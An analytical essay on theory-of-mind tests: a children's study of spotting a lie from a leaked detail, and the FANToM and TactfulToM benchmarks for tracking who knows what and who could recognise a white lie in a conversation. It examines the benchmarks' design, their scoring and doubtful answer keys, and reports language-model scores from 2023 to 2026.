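Yeter and colleagues recruited 128 Dutch-speaking children aged four to fourteen at science festivals. The children heard about a mother who finds a half-eaten apple in her bed and asks her two sons, "Who put something in my bed?" Peter says he did not put anything in her bed. Tom says he did not put an apple in her bed. The mother never mentioned an apple, so Tom has revealed something he should not know, which the researchers call semantic leakage. They asked each child who had put the apple there and why the child thought so. They avoided the word "lying" because young children do not fully understand it.

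Most of the children (87%) named Tom, but guessing would give 50%, and some gave reasons such as the colour of his shirt. A more informative figure is the 73% who named Tom and pointed to the leak. Only one of the four five-year-olds did so, compared with 70% of six-year-olds, 90% of nine-year-olds and every child from twelve up. Yeter and colleagues report that adults reached 90% in an earlier study, although adults do no better than chance when a lie comes without a leak.

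This task tests information access, although it looks like a test of noticing suspicious wording. If his mother had said "apple", Tom's sentence would be an ordinary denial. Peter, who heard her question, could catch Tom, but somebody who came in after it could not. The leak also doesn't prove that Tom lied, although children are scored as if it did. Tom might know about the apple because he watched Peter put it there, as Yeter and colleagues note in passing, and then his denial would be true. Strictly, the children have recognised only that Tom knows more than his mother told him.

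The same children answered first- and second-order questions about a chocolate bar story like Murat's. Among the 107 who could explain their first-order answer, 79% caught the leak, compared with 43% of the 21 who could not. After a correction for age, the first group's odds of catching it were still about three times the second group's, but the second group was so small that the true ratio could be anywhere from about one to nine. Second-order answers did not improve the prediction. Yeter and colleagues conclude that theory of mind is crucial for detecting lies. That seems too strong, since nine of the 21 children who could not explain their first-order answer still caught the leak.

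### What a test has to rule out

Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, reviewed the classic tests and found that most do not require the test-taker to represent another person's mental state. They propose two criteria. The first, non-merging, requires the test-taker to keep their own mental state distinct from the other person's. Kim and colleagues illustrate it with two people who both believe that the TV remote is on the sofa. If one says the other thinks it is on the sofa, nobody can tell whose belief the answer came from. The second criterion, mentalizing, requires that no simpler process can explain success.

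According to *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, false-belief tasks and the Strange Stories meet these standards, but the popular Reading the Mind in the Eyes test does not. It asks people to match photographs of eyes to words for mental states, and it falls short because they can do this by recognising and classifying expressions.

By the non-merging criterion, Ben is a better test case than Cleo, who knows as much about Ana's Saturday as the reader does.

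A test meets this criterion if the correct answer differs from the one the test-taker would give from their own knowledge. FANToM meets it because some characters miss part of the conversation. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) objects that evaluations of language models often fail the criterion because the model is usually given the entire conversation, but a child who watches Sally and Anne sees everything too.

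Mentalizing is harder to establish, because researchers must first think of simpler processes that could produce the same results. *Human but not robotic gaze facilitates action prediction*, a study of how people read minds from gaze, included a turning object with a plainly non-biological shape to check that a change of direction alone could not explain its findings. Even the false-belief task measures mentalizing only if children are not simply assuming that anyone who was absent must be mistaken. The same assumption gives the right answer about Ben, who was out of the room when Ana confided in Cleo, but it would give the wrong answer if Cleo had messaged him about it before he came back.

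## How do conversation tests establish who knows a fact?

In the false-belief task, Sally misses a single event, but someone who steps out of a group conversation misses everything the others say until she comes back, and several people may step out at different times. Kim and colleagues adapted the task to this setting in FANToM, which was, as far as they knew, the first theory-of-mind test for language models to use conversations. TactfulToM later adapted FANToM's questions to lies.

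Most earlier benchmarks used short stories, whose writers can reveal the answer through what they choose to mention. If the writer mentions that Carlos did not see someone move the apple and so does not know where it is, a model only has to repeat this. People in conversation rarely spell out who is unaware of what. If one of them goes to get coffee, the reader has to work out what she misses.

FANToM still makes it easy to tell when characters leave and return. They announce that they are leaving, and they come back with lines such as "Hey, I'm back". A reader has to connect these announcements with what the others said in between, but never has to notice that someone left without saying so.

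Kim and colleagues had language models write nearly all of the material. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, produced small talk on topics such as pets or retirement. Each conversation starts with two or three characters, and up to five take part at once. The researchers picked characters at random to leave, each with one of 64 ready-made excuses, such as an expiring parking meter. Whenever someone came back, GPT-4 compared the conversation before and after the return, listed what the others had shared during the absence but not repeated afterwards, and turned that list into factual questions.

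This produced 256 conversations and about 10,000 questions. Crowdworkers checked every conversation and verified the answers to the multiple-choice belief questions. The researchers removed the roughly 8.6% of question sets that the workers marked as wrong.

### One missed fact and the questions about it

In the paper's main example, Kailey leaves to get coffee. While she is away, Linda tells David and Sally that her dog is a golden retriever. Kailey returns, and nobody repeats the breed.

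The factual question, "What is the breed of Linda's dog?", has two answers. The full answer, a golden retriever, is based on the part of the conversation that Kailey missed. The limited answer, that there is no information about the breed, is based only on the part she heard. Every other question in the set depends on the difference between these answers, which is the information Kailey lacks.

| Question | Right answer | What the reader has to work out |
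|---|---|---|
| Fact: What is the breed of Linda's dog? | A golden retriever | the fact |
| Belief: What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | She does not know | what Kailey heard, and what she would think as a result |
| Answerability, list: Who knows the correct answer to this question? | Linda, David, Sally | the fact, then who heard it |
| Answerability, binary: Does David know the correct answer to this question? | Yes | the fact, then whether David heard it |
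| Info accessibility, list: Who knows about this information? | Linda, David, Sally | who heard it |
| Info accessibility, binary: Does Sally know about this information? | Yes | whether Sally heard it |

An info accessibility question states the fact and asks who knows it. An answerability question withholds the fact and asks who could answer the factual question correctly. Both have the same right answer, so a model that passes the first and fails the second has probably not found the fact, while a model that fails both may have lost track of who was there. In list format, the model names everyone who qualifies at once, and in binary format it answers yes or no about each character in turn.

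The belief question has a free-answer version and a version with two options. The options, which reword the full and limited answers, are that Kailey believes Linda has a golden retriever and that Kailey does not know the breed. The wrong option repeats more words from the conversation, so a model that only matches words will tend to pick it. Kim and colleagues use this design to try to meet Quesque and Rossetti's demand that no simpler process should explain success.

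The limited answer sometimes attributes a belief to the absent character rather than ignorance. In another conversation, Anna tells Sabrina that she gets through hard workouts by reminding herself why she wanted to get fit. Gina misses this, then comes back and hears Anna say that energetic songs motivate her. According to the answer key, Gina believes that Anna motivates herself with music. That is a plausible guess, but Gina may never have formed that belief.

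### Scoring, and what "illusory" means

A list earns no partial credit, so a model that answers "Linda, David, Sally, Kailey" scores zero, the same as one that names nobody. For free-form answers to the belief question, a program converts the text into a vector, a string of numbers that represents its meaning, and checks whether it is closer to Kailey's view or to the omniscient one. Gibberish is sometimes closer to Kailey's, so the researchers also measure how many words the answer shares with the correct one.

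The strictest score counts a set of questions about the same piece of information only if the model correctly answers all six types of belief, answerability and info accessibility question. Kim and colleagues compare models with people using a slightly easier version that leaves out the free-answer belief questions. The whole-set results for 2023 below also use this easier version.

Whole-set scores fall much faster than scores on single questions. With four characters, a set contains at least one two-option belief question, two lists and eight yes-or-no questions, which makes 11 answers. If a model got each of them right with probability p, and its errors were independent, it would complete the set with probability p¹¹:

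0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57 and 0.90¹¹ ≈ 0.31

This is only a rough guide because real errors cluster. A model that misplaces Kailey once, for example, is likely to misplace her again. Still, a model can score high on each question and low on the whole set.

Kim and colleagues introduced the strict scores to expose what they call illusory theory of mind, in which a model answers some questions correctly but fails others that require the same reasoning. Suppose a model picks "Kailey does not know the breed" and then includes Kailey in the list of people who know it. The model seems to understand what Kailey knows when it gives the first answer, but the second suggests that it reached the first some other way, perhaps by luck.

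Inconsistent answers don't prove that a model's theory of mind is "illusory". A model may also fail a set because it leaves a name out of a long list or gives its answer in a form that the scoring program cannot read. People fail some sets too, and nobody concludes that their theory of mind is an illusion. Inconsistency does show that one correct answer about Kailey is weak evidence that the model will treat her as uninformed the next time.

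### What the first models did in 2023

Eleven graduate students in computer science worked through 32 sets, one person per set, and got 28 of them entirely right (87.5%). They needed fewer correct answers per set than the models did, because the researchers considered the yes-or-no questions redundant for people who had already made the lists. With only 32 sets, each one changes the score by about three percentage points.

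Neither point comes close to explaining the gap. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4 in June and again in October 2023, under the same version name. With chain-of-thought prompting, which instructs a model to reason step by step before it answers, GPT-4 completed 26.6% of sets in June and 14.8% in October. Without it, GPT-4 completed 12.3% and 4.1%. These tests used only the stretch of conversation around the absence. When GPT-4 had to find the relevant part in the full conversation, its June score with chain-of-thought prompting fell to 15.4%.

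The best-performing model was Flan-T5-XL, which the researchers trained on FANToM conversations about some topics and tested on others. Even after this training, it completed only 53.7% of sets and answered less consistently than the students. It nearly matched them on two-option belief questions (93.4% against 93.8%), but it got only 78.7% of answerability lists and 75.0% of info accessibility lists right, while the students got 90.6% of each.

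GPT-4's results in June, without chain-of-thought prompting, fit the definition of illusory theory of mind. It got 73.3% of the two-option belief questions right, but only 37.8% of the answerability lists and 36.4% of the info accessibility lists, even though working out what Kailey believes about the dog requires first working out whether she heard about it. Part of this gap comes from the formats, since a random guess is right half the time with two options but only one time in 16 when picking names from four. On yes-or-no questions, by contrast, GPT-4 scored 85.9 for answerability and 90.3 for info accessibility on F1, a measure that balances missed people against wrongly included ones. Most models also scored lower on yes-or-no answerability questions, where they had to find the fact themselves, than on yes-or-no info accessibility questions. The list questions showed no such pattern.

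When models got a list wrong, they more often added people who did not know the fact than left out people who did. An omniscient reader makes the same mistake by counting Ben among those who could see through Ana's excuse. Chain-of-thought prompting reduced this error, but most models then left out more of the people who did know. Step-by-step reasoning seems to have helped models recognise when someone did not know the fact, but not to have improved their overall judgement of who knew it.

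FANToM also includes second-order questions, such as what Linda thinks about Kailey's belief. Children find these harder than first-order questions, but GPT-4 did slightly better on them in June (66.7% against 63.8%), probably because the two kinds of question often have the same answer. Linda knows that Kailey was away, so she correctly thinks that Kailey does not know the breed. A model can therefore answer correctly by reporting Kailey's belief without considering Linda's. In the story of Murat's chocolate, that shortcut gives the wrong answer, the toy box.

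### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Later models do much better on some of these measures, but research groups count different things, so their figures do not form a single series. Two papers from 2025 report results for whole sets, both using 64 short conversations with 1,086 questions.

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, tried a method they call thought-tracing. A model goes through the conversation step by step and proposes several hypotheses about what a character is thinking. The model weights each hypothesis by how well it explains what the character does next, then adds a summary to the conversation before answering. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Models*, instead had a model rewrite the conversation as a structured record of what each character observed and did at each moment.

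| Model | Whole sets right with chain-of-thought prompting | With the added method | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.7% | 54.7% | Kim and colleagues, 2025 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.9% | 32.1% | Kim and colleagues, 2025 |
| GPT-4o | 39.6% | 49.1% | Zhou and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.1% | 54.7% | Zhou and colleagues |
| o1 | 41.5% | 62.3% | Zhou and colleagues |
| o3-mini | 5.7% | 17.0% | Zhou and colleagues |

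Companies train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, o1 and o3-mini to work through a problem at length before answering, but this training did not guarantee a good score. In the thought-tracing experiments, DeepSeek-R1 scored only 37.9%. This was lower than GPT-4o's score when told to think step by step, and 11 points below what Zhou and colleagues found for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning models also scored much lower without extra instructions on how to format their answers, so some of their failures may have had little to do with who knew what.

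de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, looked at these benchmark results alongside their own experiments with classic psychological tests. They conclude that reasoning models find the correct solution more reliably, but do not reason about minds in a fundamentally new way. If so, the advantage should be largest where a single slip costs a whole set. GPT-4o managed only 11.1% of sets without chain-of-thought prompting.

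Newer models seem to do better on single questions. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 324 of FANToM's belief questions. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-5.4 answered 88.0% correctly, Gemini 3 Flash 83.0% and the smaller Gemma 4 68.8%. The paper's own method, RecToM, builds up what a character has observed event by event and relies on the principle of inertia from the false-belief tasks. It raised GPT-5.4's score to 97.5%, above the 93.8% the students scored on two-option belief questions in 2023. None of these is a whole-set score, so they do not show whether GPT-5.4 would match the students' whole-set score of 87.5%.

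Some errors remained with RecToM. Sometimes the model treated a character who arrived near the end of a discussion as having heard all of it. In other cases, it assumed that a latecomer who heard later remarks also knew the earlier remarks they were related to.

Even recent models do badly on belief questions when they do little reasoning. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna at low reasoning effort on FANToM. Luna answered 97.7% of the control questions correctly and 77.4% of the questions about who had access to the information, but only 24.2% of the two-option belief questions. Random guessing would average 50% on the belief questions. Luna scored lower because it usually chose the option in which the absent character knew what she had missed. DeepSeek V4-Flash, with reasoning switched off, scored 39.6% on the same questions.

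Whole sets also remain hard in some recent tests. In *CogRSI* (November 2026), chain-of-thought prompting gave 68.2% on belief questions but only 14.4% on whole sets by the strictest score. Sampling six answers and keeping the most common one raised this to 18.2%. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) uses a different test of higher-order beliefs, which mixes stories and dialogues. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered about 59% of its questions correctly with chain-of-thought prompting but no extended thinking. FANToM's belief questions are therefore no longer difficult for a strong model that reasons first, but success on them does not yet show that a model can keep a whole set of answers consistent.

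### Presence means knowledge

FANToM's answers to "who knows?" rest on a simple assumption. If f is a fact that comes up in the conversation and x is a character,

x knows f ⟺ x was present at some moment when somebody said f

FANToM counts a participant as knowing a fact if they were present when it was said, and as not knowing it otherwise. Percept-FANToM, a later version, adds labels for who perceived each utterance, but the original questions need only a record of who was present.

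Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, tested how much of FANToM's difficulty comes from tracking who heard what. They had a model translate each conversation into a list of events, such as who moved and who told whom what. An ordinary program then used the list to record who had heard each utterance, and the model answered the questions using this record. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score across question types rose from 40.5% with chain-of-thought prompting to 79.3% with this method. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on complex benchmarks of this kind mainly because they parse conversations and track events poorly, rather than because they can't reason about beliefs.

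They compare their results with the students' 87.5%, which they mistake for the average score on single questions. It is the share of question sets answered entirely correctly, so the gap between the models and people is wider than their paper suggests. Their diagnosis is more convincing, because the answer key is a record of who was present for each part of the conversation, and a program that keeps such a record should get most answers right. The skill still matters, because an assistant in a shared channel needs the same record.

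The assumption leaves out several reasons why who was present may differ from who knows the fact, including inattention. David counts as knowing the breed because he was there when Linda mentioned it, even if he was reading his phone. This is a sensible default for a written transcript, since the reader has no evidence that David was distracted. It is less safe in a workplace channel, where a member may not have opened a message for days.

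People can also know a fact from before the conversation. The instructions for generating FANToM's conversations describe the characters as strangers who have just met at a social event, so Kailey cannot have known about the dog beforehand. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this restricts the test to one kind of relationship. A coworker who missed a conversation may have learned the same thing a week earlier, as Eve learned about the office closure from her employer.

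FANToM would not catch a model that followed the cruder rule that anyone who missed the first mention of a fact does not know it, even if someone repeated it to them later. In a conversation about retirement, Cory mentions that he has a 401(k), an American workplace pension account, before Alec joins. After Alec arrives, Zachary tells him about it, so Alec knows about the account and the formula above counts him correctly. However, FANToM's question is about what kind of funds Hazel has been investing in, which nobody repeated to Alec. This selection is deliberate, because GPT-4 had instructions to list only information that did not come up again after the return. A test in which Cleo messages Ben about Ana's Saturday would catch a model that used the cruder rule.

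Inference is the hardest to handle, because people can know things that nobody told them. Suppose Kailey came back and heard Linda complain about golden hair on the sofa and a dog that retrieves every shoe in the house. She might well guess the breed, but nobody has said it since her return, so the answer key could leave her off the list. FANToM credits Gina with a conclusion about Anna's music, but that conclusion misses what Anna actually said. The students' lists disagreed with the answer key in three of 32 cases for each kind of question, and some of these may have been reasonable inferences rather than mistakes.

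The assumption also holds only if speakers tell the truth. FANToM treats what Linda says about her dog as fact, so it counts everyone who heard her as knowing the breed. Ben was in the room when Ana falsely said she had to work on Saturday, so he came away with a false belief.

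## How does a test ask which participants could recognise the lie?

In TactfulToM, unlike in FANToM, one character lies. Liu and colleagues kept FANToM's setup, in which characters leave and return, and used it to control who hears the lie and who hears the truth. They built the benchmark to test whether models understand white lies in general, and only one of its question types concerns who could recognise the lie. The right answer to that type of question depends on how they planned the conversations.

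### Reason, lie and truth

Each conversation starts from a plan that Liu and colleagues call a triplet: the lie, the truth, and the real reason for telling the lie. In Ana's excuse, the lie is that she must work on Saturday, the truth is that she is free, and the real reason is that she wants to get out of Ben's dinner without hurting him.

Liu and colleagues collected examples of white lies from interviews, social media and other online sources, and wrote 100 triplets, which graduate students checked for logical consistency. The team sorted the lies into five classes by motive. It also separated lies told purely for the other person's benefit from lies that benefit both sides, following Erat and Gneezy's research on white lies.

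| Class | Share of conversations | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Social evasion | 36% | both |
| Preserving imagination | 9% | the person lied to |
| Emotional soothing | 14% | the person lied to |
| Building confidence | 16% | the person lied to |
| Hiding a mistake | 25% | both |

Ana's excuse would count as social evasion, while telling a child that Santa is real counts as preserving imagination. Lies of this second class differ from the others because a listener can recognise them without hearing the truth in the conversation. A child's aunt already knows the truth about Santa, but a listener can know the truth behind an excuse like Ana's only from what somebody said.

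How much somebody says is the other thing that varies. Suppose that the liar wants to decline an invitation politely and claims to have a reservation tonight. Liu and colleagues use three difficulty levels:

- Level 1: the conversation includes a truth that contradicts the lie, such as "L does not have a reservation tonight".
- Level 2: it includes a truth that does not settle the matter, such as "L hasn't decided what to do tonight".
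- Level 3: it includes no truth, only the real reason.

Not every triplet suits all three levels, so the researchers chose the levels that made sense for each.

They call the truth at level 2 "non-falsifiable", meaning that a listener who knows it cannot show that the lie is false. The truth in their example is stronger evidence than that label suggests. Somebody who hasn't decided what to do tonight probably has no reservation, although they could have made one since. At level 3, a listener knows only that the liar would like to get out of the invitation. This makes the excuse suspicious, but people who want an excuse sometimes have a real one.

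### Who is present when

The four roles differ in which parts of the triplet a character can access. The liar and the accomplice know all three parts, the observer knows only the truth, and the target hears only the lie. In the office example, Ben is the target and Dev is the observer. Cleo has the accomplice's information, though she does nothing to help. Eve, who knew about the office closure but not whether Ana did, has no counterpart in TactfulToM.

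GPT-4o wrote the conversations in four steps, each with its own prompt.

| Step | Who is present | What comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all four | small talk on a given topic |
| 2 | liar and accomplice, after the other two leave | the real reason |
| 3 | liar, accomplice and observer | the truth; the observer then leaves again |
| 4 | liar, accomplice and target | the lie |

The prompts required GPT-4o to have characters announce in their own words that they were leaving or had come back, and to leave out narration, so a reader cannot spot the lie from a description of somebody blushing. The prompts also barred characters from recapping what a returning character had missed. A recap might reveal the real reason to the observer in step 3, or the truth to the target in step 4.

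GPT-4o was an odd choice to write the dialogue, because Liu and colleagues' preliminary tests had shown it was poor at detecting white lies. They worked around this by never asking it to write a whole white lie. Each of the last three steps introduces one part of the triplet, so the model has to handle only that part. The dialogue still got worse in the later steps, and the researchers typically generated three or four versions of each to get one worth keeping.

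The step-4 prompt has the liar and the accomplice tell the lie together. In these "multi-liar" conversations, everybody in the room is either telling the lie or is its target. Nobody is in Cleo's position of hearing somebody else's lie and recognising it. The observer, the one character who might have recognised it independently, has just left.

The researchers also required that nobody except the liar know anything about the triplet before the conversation. With this restriction and the step order, an observer who learns the truth can also tell that the liar knows it, because the liar is present when the truth comes up in step 3. At level 1, this largely rules out Eve's doubt about whether the speaker was lying or mistaken. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction makes the conversations less realistic, because people usually have some prior impression of one another.

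### What the researchers checked

For the final check, Liu and colleagues gave 79 candidates recruited online a qualification test. The candidates read three conversations, two of which had some sentences out of order, and had to find the incoherent ones and explain what was wrong. The researchers kept 21 candidates. Three people then read each TactfulToM conversation and flagged any problem with its coherence, its safety or the authenticity of the white lie. Seven of the 100 conversations were flagged, but none by a majority of its readers, so the researchers kept all 100.

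This check covers only the conversations, whereas FANToM's also covered some of the answers. In TactfulToM, a program fills question templates with the parts of the triplet and the characters' roles, so the answers about who knows what come from the plan. If GPT-4o departs from the plan and a character never hears something that someone in their role should know, the answer may not match the conversation.

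The finished benchmark has about 6,700 questions. Its conversations average 32.6 turns, compared with 24.5 in FANToM. However, the percentages Liu and colleagues report for individual question types fit only 84 of the 100 conversations: 34 at level 1, 27 at level 2 and 23 at level 3. The other 16 would all come from the classes on emotional soothing and hiding a mistake. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

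### Three tiers of questions

Liu and colleagues arrange the questions in three tiers. The first is about who has which information, the second whether the reader understands the lie, and the third how the lie looks to the characters. For Ana's excuse, the questions would be roughly as follows.

| Tier | Type | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Fact | Who discussed Ana being free on Saturday? |
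| | Belief | What does Ana believe about Ben's belief regarding her Saturday? |
| | Info accessibility | Who knows that Ana wants to spare Ben's feelings? |
| | Answerability | Who knows the correct answer to the fact question? |
| Understanding | Comprehension | Was what Ana told Ben, that she must work on Saturday, true? |
| | Justification | Why did Ana tell Ben that? |
| Reasoning | Lie ability | What did Ana believe about Ben's knowledge when she told him? |
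| | Lie detectability | Who knows the correct answer to the comprehension question? |

The questions that ask for a list of people also come in a yes-or-no version, and most multiple-choice questions have a free-answer version. The researchers leave out the info accessibility and lie ability questions when the real reason for the lie is that the target would be upset, as when adults hide a grandmother's death from a child. They reason that the target's sadness is not a piece of information that some characters have and others lack.

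The question types in the first tier take their names from FANToM, but the answerability question serves a different function. TactfulToM's published template for the fact question begins "Who discussed" and then states the truth or the real reason, so the answerability question built on it reveals the information that its FANToM counterpart withholds. TactfulToM's version asks who knows which people took part in a discussion, rather than who knows what they discussed.

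The comprehension and justification questions come from the Strange Stories. The wrong options for the justification questions are other explanations that fit the conversation, so a model cannot rule them out just by looking for a contradiction.

### The liar's view and everyone else's

Both question types in the third tier are new. Lie ability concerns what the liar believes about the target. The right option follows a fixed pattern: Ana told Ben that she had to work because she believed he was unaware of her real reason. The three wrong options change what she believes about him, or whether she believes it. With a for Ana, b for Ben and r for the real reason, the right option and one of the wrong ones are

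B_a ¬B_b r  (Ana believes that Ben is unaware of r)

¬B_a B_b r  (Ana is unaware that Ben believes r)

Liu and colleagues define "unaware" as "does not believe" when they describe how they generate wrong options. Under this definition, the "wrong" option follows from the right one. If Ana believes that Ben does not believe r, and her beliefs are consistent, she cannot also believe that he does. The question still works in ordinary English, because "Ana is unaware that Ben believes it" suggests that Ben does believe it. But a model that applies the definition strictly has two true options and must pick the one that better explains why Ana lied.

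The template also concerns knowledge of the real reason, but the lie's success depends more on whether the listener knows the truth. If Ana thought Ben knew that her Saturday was free, she would hardly tell him she had to work, even if she was sure he didn't know why she wanted to avoid his dinner. Van Ditmarsch's optional condition for lying, B_a ¬B_b ¬p, is about the truth and avoids this problem.

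Lie detectability concerns what the other characters know. When Ben stands unnoticed in the doorway while Ana confides in Cleo, Ana still believes that he knows nothing, so the answer to the lie ability question stays the same. But Ben now knows that her excuse is false, so he belongs on the lie detectability list.

The lie detectability question repeats the comprehension question and then asks for all the characters "who know the precise correct answer to this question". Liu and colleagues classify this as second-order reasoning. Taken literally, the question needs only first-order beliefs, because a character can know whether Ana has to work without having a view about what Ana believes. Recognising a lie requires such a view.

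TactfulToM's design makes this gap smaller than it looks, because the observer at level 1 learned the truth in the liar's presence and so could recognise the statement as a lie if somebody repeated it. The literal question can therefore substitute for the harder one as long as the conversation follows that design, but it would not work in a conversation that included someone like Eve.

### Jamey's weekend

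Liu and colleagues print one conversation in full. Four friends, Jamey, Marithza, Donyae and Pearl, talk about their favourite food and decide to hold a cooking night. Donyae leaves to submit some papers and Pearl leaves to make a phone call. Jamey then tells Marithza that casual places are better than upscale ones, which can get expensive if you go too often. Marithza agrees that upscale places can feel stiff.

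Donyae comes back, hears that Jamey and Marithza would like to hold the cooking night at someone's house, and leaves again for a meeting. Pearl returns and suggests that they all try a new Italian restaurant at the weekend. Jamey says it sounds amazing, but adds, "I have to work this weekend". Marithza accepts the invitation, and Pearl wishes Jamey good luck with work.

Jamey is the liar, Marithza the accomplice, Donyae the observer and Pearl the target, based on the order in which they come and go. The answer to the justification question is that Jamey wanted to decline politely without making Pearl feel bad about choosing an expensive restaurant. Nobody mentions Jamey's actual plans for the weekend, so the conversation looks like a level 3 item, though the paper does not label it.

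| | Heard Jamey's view of upscale restaurants | Heard the excuse | Knows whether Jamey has to work | Could infer that the excuse is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamey (liar) | yes (said it) | yes (said it) | yes | no need to |
| Marithza (accomplice) | yes | yes | no | could suspect it |
| Donyae (observer) | no | no | no | no |
| Pearl (target) | no | yes | no | no |

Marithza is the only difficult case. The plan gives the accomplice access to the real reason, but Jamey talks about restaurants before Pearl has invited anyone, so Marithza knows only Jamey's general preference. To recognise the lie, Marithza must assume that the new restaurant is expensive, that Jamey dislikes such places enough to stay away, and that Jamey would invent an excuse rather than say so. Pearl introduces the restaurant with "speaking of five-star", which might suggest that it is expensive, but the phrase refers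 back to Jamey's joke about turning their homes into five-star restaurants.

Marithza's own behaviour weakens the inference further. Marithza has just agreed with Jamey about upscale places, yet accepts Pearl's invitation at once and looks forward to the truffle pasta. A preference for casual restaurants evidently does not stop people from going to this one. Marithza also promises to tell Jamey all about the meal, which a friend might do either because they believe the excuse or because they are tactfully playing along. As with the train ticket on Ana's desk, the evidence gives grounds for suspicion but is not enough to recognise a lie.

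Donyae, the observer, has even less to go on. The observer is supposed to know the truth, but at level 3 there is no truth to know, and Donyae returns only to hear about plans for the cooking night. Pearl intends to tell Donyae about the restaurant, but if the excuse came up then, Donyae would have no more reason than Pearl to doubt it.

The same problem affects the omniscient reader. One of the wrong options for the justification question is that Jamey "actually has to work this weekend". The researchers' rules require wrong options to be consistent with the conversation, and nothing anybody says rules this one out. A reader can reject it because the excuse sounds like a polite refusal, or because the question comes from a benchmark of white lies, but cannot find the answer in the text.

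A strict reader should therefore name only Jamey in answer to the lie detectability question for this conversation. A reader who relies on the roles would add Marithza, because an accomplice is supposed to know everything. If the answer key is also based on the roles, the strict reader would be marked wrong for being careful about what Marithza heard.

### Which names the answer should contain

The uncertainty extends beyond level 3 because Liu and colleagues describe lie detectability in three inconsistent ways. In the template, the question is who knows whether the statement is true. In their description of the question type, it is which characters "have sufficient information to recognize deception", which is closer to the meaning of deception detectability used here. When they discuss the results, they write that genuine detection of a white lie also requires understanding its protective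 intention. The correct names depend on which description one adopts.

| Standard | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows whether the statement is true | liar, accomplice, observer | liar; the accomplice and perhaps the observer by inference | liar; the accomplice by inference |
| Heard the statement and can tell it is a lie | liar, accomplice | liar; the accomplice by inference | liar; the accomplice by inference |
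| Also understands the kind intention | liar, accomplice | liar; the accomplice by inference | liar; the accomplice by inference |

At level 1, the answer depends on whether the observer counts. Taken literally, the question includes the observer, who knows the fact that makes the statement false. But the observer left before anybody told the lie and, like Dev, had nothing to recognise at that moment. The observer also never learns the real reason, so fails the strictest standard even after hearing about the lie from somebody else.

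The liar raises a similar but smaller problem. The liar knows whether the statement is true, so a literal answer would include them. A model that took the question to be about detecting the lie might leave them out, since nobody needs to detect their own lie. The reported scores fit a rule that a list counts only if it names exactly the right people, and under that rule the model would get no credit for the item.

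An example that Liu and colleagues use to introduce the benchmark raises another difficulty. David tells Lily, who dreams of becoming a musician, that she is very talented at music. The others had earlier remarked, in front of Adrian but not Lily, that she sometimes struggles with the theory. This puts Adrian in the observer's position, but a talented musician may struggle with theory, so what he heard does not contradict what David told her. Whether Lily is "very talented" is also partly a matter of opinion, and it is hard to see who could know the "precise correct answer". The example includes the detectability question but not the names that make up its answer.

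The paper does not specify which names the key lists at each level. According to the *Responsible NLP Checklist* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) that accompanies the paper, the code, the data and the full instructions to the human annotators are in an online repository.

The published scores are consistent with three yes-or-no questions about detectability per conversation, even though there are four characters. In the nine conversations about preserving imagination, OpenAI's o1 got all of these questions right but none of the detectability lists. It got 43% of the info accessibility lists right in the same class, so the list format alone doesn't explain the failure. Perhaps the yes-or-no questions skip one character, and o1's lists differ from the answer key on that character. That character is most likely the liar or the observer, since a reader could reasonably include or exclude either.

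However, people scored about 91% on the list version, which suggests that the key doesn't leave out anyone the wording plainly covers. Models also give inconsistent answers across formats, as GPT-4 did on FANToM, so o1's pattern may have nothing to do with the key.

The question would be clearer if it asked which of the people who heard the excuse, apart from Jamey, could tell that it was a lie. That wording would settle whether to count the liar and the observer, but not whether to count Marithza, which depends on whether the test treats a reasonable guess as knowledge.

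## How well do models answer, and at which step do they fail?

People scored 90.65% at listing who could recognise the lie in TactfulToM's conversations. GPT-4o, the best of the eight models in Liu and colleagues' results table, named exactly the right characters in a third of the conversations.

That table gives a separate score for each of the five classes of white lie, so the totals below are computed from it. The percentages are consistent with class sizes of 36, 9, 7, 16 and 16 conversations, or 84 in all. With those sizes, GPT-4o's scores when it answered directly correspond to 13 + 6 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 28 correct lists. Adding up the belief questions in the same way gives 61.56% for GPT-4o, which matches an overall figure printed elsewhere in the paper.

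| Model | Lie detectability lists right (of 84) | Info accessibility lists right (of 140) | Belief questions right (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28 (33%) | 59 (42%) | 61.6% |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 6 (7%) | 20 (14%) | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20 (24%) | 78 (56%) | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, chain of thought | 23 (27%) | 71 (51%) | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 (24%) | 58 (41%) | 66.3% |
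| o3-mini | 18 (21%) | 42 (30%) | 52.9% |
| QwQ | 10 (12%) | 36 (26%) | 52.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 (8%) | 35 (25%) | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.3 | 5 (6%) | 31 (22%) | 45.5% |
| o1 | 4 (5%) | 52 (37%) | 40.6% |

People may have been marked more leniently than the models. Liu and colleagues collected two or three responses to each of 15 question sets, or 30 to 45 in total, and no whole number of correct lists out of a total in that range gives the human score of 90.65%. People may have received partial credit for lists that were nearly right, whereas the models' scores fit all-or-nothing marking. If 90.65% is the share of individual names that people judged correctly, and their errors on the four names in a list were independent, they would have got about 68% of the lists entirely right (0.9065⁴), which is still twice GPT-4o's share.

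All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published TactfulToM results for any 2026 model.

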